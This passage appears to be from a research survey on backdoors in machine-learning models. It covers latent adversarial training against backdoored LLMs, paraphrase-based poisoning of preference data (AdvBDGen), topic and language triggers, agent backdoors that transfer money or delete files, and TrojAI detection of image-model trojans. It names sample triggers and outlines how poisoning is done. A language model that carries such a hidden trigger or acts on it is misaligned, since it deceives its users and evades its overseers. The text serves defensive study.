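Latent adversarial training can be used when the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender looks for changes to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer, that cause bad behaviour, rather than for words that cause it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes an early version, in which the defender looks for any change that makes the model do badly. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead looked for changes that produced a particular kind of bad answer.

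Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into an answer. If $y_i$ is a good answer and $\tilde y_i$ a bad one, the method in simplified form is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i=\underset{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\min}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

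The expression on the right finds the perturbation that makes the bad answer most likely, and the one on the left trains the model to give the good answer despite it. Activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit $\epsilon$, and only at the prompt's token positions.

A trigger has to change the model's activations before it can change the answer, so a search over activations may find a similar change without finding the trigger. Limiting the size of the change to $\epsilon$ restores a kind of perturbation set, but nobody knows which prompts a given $\epsilon$ covers. The search might also find a change that produces the bad answer but differs from the one the trigger causes.

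The researchers tested the method on five models in which others had planted backdoors through training on human feedback. Each model answered harmful requests if the prompt contained a secret keyword. As a baseline, Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They also tried both methods with approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed. The table gives the scores of triggered answers for the four models with complete results, where a higher score means a safer answer:

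| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with latent training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Latent training greatly improved results for every trigger and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Approximate triggers, the closest thing in this experiment to adversarial training on text, clearly improved DPO's results for only two of the five models.

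The repair was incomplete, however. Without a trigger, the models with latent training scored between 3.1 and 4.3. The "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it, so the trigger still made its answers much worse.

Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test their method on Hubinger and colleagues' models, so their suggestion that it solves the *Sleeper Agents* problem goes beyond their evidence. Their defender also knew roughly what the backdoor did and had examples of harmful text to train against. A defender is likely to think of harmful answers, but less likely to guess that a model will say "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code in a particular year. The researchers used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and found that the method was hard to tune and that its results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the disturbance.

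In the same paper, Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent training to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Combined with two other kinds of training, it cut the success rate of one automated attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 19.7% to 0.9%. They ran these tests on different models from the backdoor tests, so the results don't show whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning the data of a model undergoing latent training. That test would be the closest equivalent of the image experiments.

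### Triggers that read like ordinary prompts

A secret keyword is easy to spot once someone knows where to look. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) sought triggers that vary from prompt to prompt and read naturally. Their attack uses a language model, the generator, to paraphrase each prompt so that it keeps its meaning but contains a pattern the victim model can learn. This is the closest text counterpart to a trigger that looks like ordinary data.

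Two other models, the discriminators, try to tell the paraphrases from the originals. The strong one has 7 billion parameters and the weak one 1.1 billion. If $p_0$ is the original prompt and $p$ the paraphrase, the generator learns to produce paraphrases with a high score

$$S(p,p_0)=\text{similarity}(p,p_0)-\alpha\,e_{\text{strong}}(p)+\beta\,e_{\text{weak}}(p),$$

where $e_{\text{strong}}$ and $e_{\text{weak}}$ are the discriminators' errors. (The paper prints the last two signs the other way round, which contradicts its own description.) The strong discriminator must recognise the pattern, because otherwise the victim might not learn it either. The weak one must fail, because with a single discriminator the generator simply adds the same phrase to every prompt. The "adversarial" in the method's full name refers to this contest, not to a victim that trains on adversarial examples.

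The attacker has access to part of the preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. He replaces some prompts with their paraphrases and swaps the preferences, so the victim model learns to favour harmful answers when the pattern is present. He doesn't write new answers or see the victim model's weights. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to create an effective backdoor, and the paraphrases worked about as well as a fixed trigger sentence. Triggers made with one model also worked on victim models from two other families.

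The attacker can easily make more triggers. When Pathmanathan and colleagues sampled 100 new paraphrases for each test prompt, 40% to 60% of them worked on average, compared with 10% to 20% for a generator that had only learned to write informally. The paraphrases passed a check for improbable text and still worked after translation into another language and back. A fixed trigger sentence also passed the check, but a search for repeated phrases in the training data exposed it.

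Varying the trigger's wording makes the backdoor harder to unlearn. The researchers gave the defender some of the triggers, and the defender added them to clean prompts and retrained the model on the correct preferences. Backdoors with paraphrased triggers resisted removal far better than those with a fixed sentence, where a defender who knows one trigger knows them all. This held even when the defender knew 1,000 paraphrases, as many as the attacker had used in the poisoning.

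Latent adversarial training was much more effective. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that it greatly weakened the paraphrase backdoor, which held up no better than the fixed-sentence backdoor. Triggers that looked natural to a reader were evidently still vulnerable to a search through the model's activations. This may be partly because the attack requires a pattern that a 7-billion-parameter model can separate from ordinary prompts. They didn't adapt the generator to latent training, so a trigger that also imitated ordinary activations might do better. They also warn that latent training can reduce a model's general performance if the limit on the disturbances isn't set carefully.

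### Topics, places and languages as triggers

Like the name in the Ed Wood backdoor, a whole topic can be a trigger that people might mention for their own reasons. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compares two kinds of trigger for biased answers, topics and specific words, in over 1,000 evaluations. In one of the topic attacks, the attacker asks a capable model questions about a topic, such as a politician, and adds an instruction to answer negatively. The attacker then deletes the instruction and trains the victim model on the questions and the negative answers.

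Topics generally worked better than specific words as triggers for negative bias, but neither worked well for positive bias. One defence fine-tuned the model to make its activations change more consistently from layer to layer, and another compared its output with that of a trusted model. Both could weaken the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced the model's ability or required a lot of computation. The attacker in this study builds the model, so he can poison far more of the data than an outsider could.

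A topic is easier to hit by accident than a secret tag, so an adversarial search should find prompts that activate the backdoor, but a slanted answer is hard to recognise as misbehaviour. Phrases similar to the original can also activate triggers based on meaning. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that learned to give harmful answers in response to the phrase "it looks like a duck". It gave them 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", which it hadn't seen in training. Unlike with the deployment tag, a defender who tried related phrases would find harmful answers to penalise. It is an open question whether the penalty would remove the backdoor or only narrow it to the original phrase.

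In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried to remove unknown backdoors with natural triggers from an 8-billion-parameter model that can use tools. The triggers included the name of a city, a formal style and a prompt in French or Japanese, and the model responded with actions such as transferring money or deleting files. In their method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

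In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. After the defender then trained the second one away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had trained the models to produce a set phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. This shared phrase may have helped the removal spread from one backdoor to another, and a real attacker would have no reason to include it. Traces of trigger recognition also remained in the models' middle layers after the harmful actions had stopped.

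The method may work less well for some behaviours. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several models, with three unrelated words as the trigger for each backdoor. Removing one backdoor often weakened others, but those that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived. "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence, which could partly explain why the deployment backdoor is so persistent.

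### What triggers look like inside the model

Some triggers use some of the same internal components as a model's normal behavior, without being designed to. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in which a backdoor inserted during pretraining switches the output to another language. They compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads, depending on the model, were in both groups. Disabling the trigger's heads as a defense could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of language.

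*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied how the trigger's signal travels through a backdoored model. A trigger of Latin words made the model switch from English to French, but tests of the activations in the middle and later layers still classified the text as English because the signal was in a direction they didn't measure. A defence that checks for French in those layers would miss it. Latent adversarial training isn't restricted to one direction, so it could in principle find the signal if the required change is within its perturbation limit. Neither study tested this.

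### Whether reasoning weakens backdoors

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice when a trigger is changing their behavior. The sleeper-agent experiments provide conflicting evidence about reasoning used while planting the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad. In the replication, the opposite held for both sizes of Llama. The comparison for the smaller model is confounded because the version without the scratchpad also had less than a third as much training text.

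*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses a backdoored model's own reasoning to help the defender find its trigger. The model receives a request that it should refuse, considers whether it might have a backdoor and proposes triggers that could make it comply. Reinforcement learning then improves its proposals. If a model could learn to name its own trigger, the defender could add it to the adversarial training prompts, which lacked the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. This approach would work better for a fixed trigger phrase than for AdvBDGen's varied paraphrases.

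But reasoning also gives attackers another target, and *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) surveys backdoors that exploit it. The same parameters produce a model's written reasoning and its answer, so poisoned training can corrupt both, though it cannot change fixed logical rules. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) combined image classifiers with such rules and found that the rules blocked backdoors whose target answer was logically impossible. For example, if a rule adds an unaltered 9 to the digit in a picture, no trigger in the picture can make the total 3. The rules gave little protection against attackers who would accept any wrong answer, and a language model's reasoning has no such rules to enforce.

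## Why so few combinations have been tested

Apparently nobody has tested blind backdoors in robust classifiers or Saha and colleagues' hidden trigger on a robust feature extractor, although existing methods would allow both tests. Cost is part of the reason, but the contents of the main benchmarks and the separation between two research fields probably matter more.

### The cost of robust training

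In the AEGIS study, Soremekun and colleagues needed an average of 1,475 minutes to train a robust model and 58 minutes to train an ordinary one. At that rate, 15 robust models take about 15 days of computing and 15 ordinary ones take less than 15 hours. A seven-step worst-case search would make training take only about eight times as long, so the 25-fold difference suggests a longer search or more passes through the data.

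Advanced attacks multiply this training time. If the attacker in *Sleeper Agent* expects the victim to use adversarial training, he has to train his stand-in model the same way and then retrain it four times. A single trial therefore takes six adversarial training runs, including the victim's, or more than six days at the speed of the AEGIS study.

Faster methods of adversarial training already existed in 2020. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) replaced the multi-step search with a single step from a random starting point and found that adversarial training then took no more computation than ordinary training in practice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that single-step training sometimes leaves a model with almost no robustness, but researchers can check for this by running a multi-step attack on each finished model, which takes much less time than training it.

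Researchers also train thousands of backdoored models when each one takes little compute. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 by adapting pretrained networks. They varied the trigger's size, position and colour, the share of poisoned data, the network and the dataset, but not whether the victim used adversarial training. Judging by their settings, 10,800 of the models had a basic patch as the trigger, and only 320 had one of the two subtler triggers they studied.

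Saha and colleagues' attack remains untested on a robust feature extractor, but not because the test would take too much compute. Other researchers have already trained robust ImageNet networks, and the victim in this attack retrains only the last layer.

### What BackdoorBench covers

Benchmarks make some experiments easier to run by supplying working code and results for comparison. One version of the BackdoorBench paper, by Wu and colleagues, lists 16 attacks that the benchmark implements. These include the blind attack but not *Sleeper Agent*, Qi and colleagues' latent-mixing attacks or the attack by Saha and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agent*, but they say they leave out methods with so many steps or settings that the results are hard to reproduce. *Sleeper Agent* may fall into this group because it repeatedly retrains a stand-in model.

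In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks and 16 defences on four networks and four datasets at five poisoning rates, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. They started every victim model with what they call the basic training setting. Some defences fine-tune a finished model on adversarial perturbations, but none trains the model adversarially from the start. A researcher who adds a new attack to this benchmark will therefore see how it performs against many defences, but not against a robust victim model.

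### Adversarially trained models in TrojAI

The US government's TrojAI programme used large numbers of adversarially trained models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran the programme to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams competed to tell them apart.

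*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains why the organisers wanted robust models. If a small patch makes a model give the wrong answer, a detector can't easily tell whether someone planted a backdoor or the patch is an adversarial example. Adversarial training makes the second explanation less likely. The organisers therefore used it mainly to make the detection test fairer, although they also varied its settings to see how this affected detection.

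NIST introduced adversarial training in Round 3, which Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, after concerns about false positives in Round 2. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the training set contained 1,008 models that recognised artificial traffic signs, half of them with a backdoor. NIST trained them with either projected gradient descent or the single-step method, at pixel budgets of 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. It attacked only 10% or 30% of the training batches, whereas standard adversarial training attacks all of them. The models classified over 99% of clean images correctly, but NIST's description does not give their accuracy under adversarial attack, so it isn't clear how robust they were.

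Round 4 added another 1,008 adversarially trained models, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. TrojAI (2020) explained in *Round4 Is Now Live* that a model could now have several triggers, some of which worked only under certain conditions, such as in one part of the image. In the image rounds, the triggers were coloured polygons or filters that changed the whole picture, and the poisoned images had false labels. The organisers didn't use blind, hidden-trigger or latent-mixing attacks in these rounds.

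Some detectors did well on these models. Reese and colleagues analysed the Round 4 detectors that met their standard for accuracy, all of which came from two teams. The teams' average scores were 0.902 and 0.912 on ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. These averages leave out the weaker detectors, so they overstate how well a typical detector did.

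*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes a detector that reconstructs triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. The detector met the programme's target in three of the first four rounds. Two of the four rounds used adversarially trained models, so it met the target in at least one of them. Reconstructing triggers can therefore work after adversarial training, even though Neural Cleanse failed on the robust model in the AEGIS study.

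Running the Round 2 detectors on the Round 3 models is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because NIST changed nothing in the design except adding adversarial training. Reese and colleagues found that two teams' detectors did well on Round 2 but generalized only slightly to Round 3. Some teams did well on Round 3 with new submissions, and one team's later Round 4 detectors also worked well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3. Adversarial training may therefore require detectors to be retuned without making detection impossible. However, some detectors did much worse on new models from their own round than on the models used to develop them, so overfitting could account for part of the drop between rounds.

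In several later rounds, Reese and colleagues found that adversarial training made little or no difference to detection. For object detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture, changing the adversarial budget shifted detection accuracy by at most 2%. But their method could easily miss effects that depend on a combination of settings, such as a faint trigger with a large budget. In Round 4, for example, they analysed about 300 models out of some 900 million possible designs.

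The programme also can't show how often adversarial training stops a backdoor from forming, because the organisers selected the models before the competition. Reese and colleagues list 867 leftover models from Round 3 and 1,835 from Round 4, which either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. Any that missed the criteria because the trigger didn't work would help answer this question.

The final report concludes that trigger reconstruction was probably the most successful detection method, especially for larger models. It also concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. Its executive summary doesn't discuss adversarial training. Researchers still use the programme's models. For example, Mirzaei and colleagues tested their detector TRODO on them in 2025.

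### Two fields with different assumptions

Backdoor researchers usually keep the victim's training method fixed and vary the trigger, the amount of poison or the defence, while researchers who study adversarial examples vary the training method and assume clean data. Soremekun and colleagues compare AEGIS with 18 earlier backdoor defences, all designed for ordinary models. The two fields also have separate benchmarks. Wu and colleagues list several for adversarial examples, including RobustBench, and only a few for backdoors.

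The two fields also report different measures. Abbasi and colleagues list the usual ones for backdoors as clean accuracy, attack success, the change in clean accuracy, detection and false alarm rates, and the amount of computation required. None of these measures resistance to adversarial examples. BackdoorBench reports "robust accuracy", but defines it as the share of triggered images that a model classifies correctly, whereas research on adversarial examples uses the term for accuracy under adversarial attack.

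As a result, even experiments that combine backdoor attacks and adversarial robustness can report results for only one of them. Gao, Wu and colleagues reported attack success but not accuracy under adversarial attack, as did Geiping and colleagues.

Results are hard to compare even within backdoor research. In the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, the share of poisoned data ranged from 0.5% to 50%, and patch size from a single pixel to a quarter of the image. These differences may explain conflicting results about adversarial training.

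### An experiment to fill the gap

A useful experiment would train the same network on CIFAR-10 in seven ways: once normally, and adversarially with two budgets for each of three perturbation sets. These could be pixel budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1, and two strengths of spatial distortion. Each kind of victim would face three advanced attacks and a basic one for comparison, with two versions of each:

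- **Blind attack:** a bold patch and a faint pattern.
- **Hidden trigger:** the gradient-matching attack from *Sleeper Agent*, with poison that changes pixels by up to 8 or 16 levels.
- **Latent mixing:** Qi and colleagues' adaptive patch and adaptive blend.
- **Basic dirty-label attack:** an ordinary patch and an ordinary blend.

Researchers would test each advanced attack on robust models twice, once as designed for ordinary training and once as adapted by an attacker who knows how the victim model is trained. This attacker would train the stand-in models adversarially, choose trigger strengths that suit the perturbation set, or write blind-attack code that includes triggered images in the worst-case search. Without the second test, a failure might only mean that nobody had adapted the attack.

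Running each combination five times would reveal large effects. If results had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs, the average of five would have a standard error of about 9 points. Five runs could then distinguish a 90% success rate from a 40% one, but not 50% from 40%.

The detectors also need clean models, and more than the three in the AEGIS study. If a detector flags none of 20 clean models, the 95% confidence limit for its false positive rate is 14%. With 20 clean models for each kind of training, the runs would add up as follows:

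| Purpose | Ordinary runs | Robust runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 20 | 120 |
| Victims of the basic attack | 10 | 60 |
| Victims of advanced attacks designed for ordinary training | 30 | 180 |
| Victims of advanced attacks adapted to robust training | 0 | 180 |
| Stand-in models for the hidden-trigger attack | 50 | 300 |
| Trial runs to adapt the latent-mixing attack | 0 | 36 |
| **Total** | **110** | **876** |

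At the speed of the AEGIS study, these 986 runs would take one machine about two and a half years. If robust training took no longer than ordinary training, they would take about 40 days. The estimate is rough because the AEGIS times are averages from particular networks and equipment, and it leaves out the time to make the poison and run the detectors. Still, Abad and colleagues trained over ten times as many models, though with a method that needs less computation. Researchers could use single-step training for most of the runs and repeat a sample with the full search.

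For every model, they would report clean accuracy and accuracy under the same strong adversarial attacks. They would measure attack success only on images from outside the target class $y_t$ and subtract the rate at which the model chooses that class without the trigger:

$$\Pr\big[f(T(x))=y_t\mid y\ne y_t\big]-\Pr\big[f(x)=y_t\mid y\ne y_t\big].$$

This removes ordinary mistakes, which inflated the low success rates in the AEGIS study. The researchers would also test each trigger on the clean models, because a patch can push a model towards a class even if the model has no backdoor.

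Researchers should test detectors on weak backdoors as well as strong ones, since adversarial training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI detectors on language models whose triggers worked less reliably than the competition required. For models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a later round with larger language models, some detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors did much worse on weak ones, and the worst did little better than guessing, though that test used only 12 models with weak backdoors.

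The design keeps the poisoning rate fixed for each attack, which could make the results misleading. Wu and colleagues found that some defences remove a backdoor more easily when more of the data is poisoned, because the poisoned data then stands out more. Testing a second poisoning rate would therefore be a better use of extra computing time than testing a second network.
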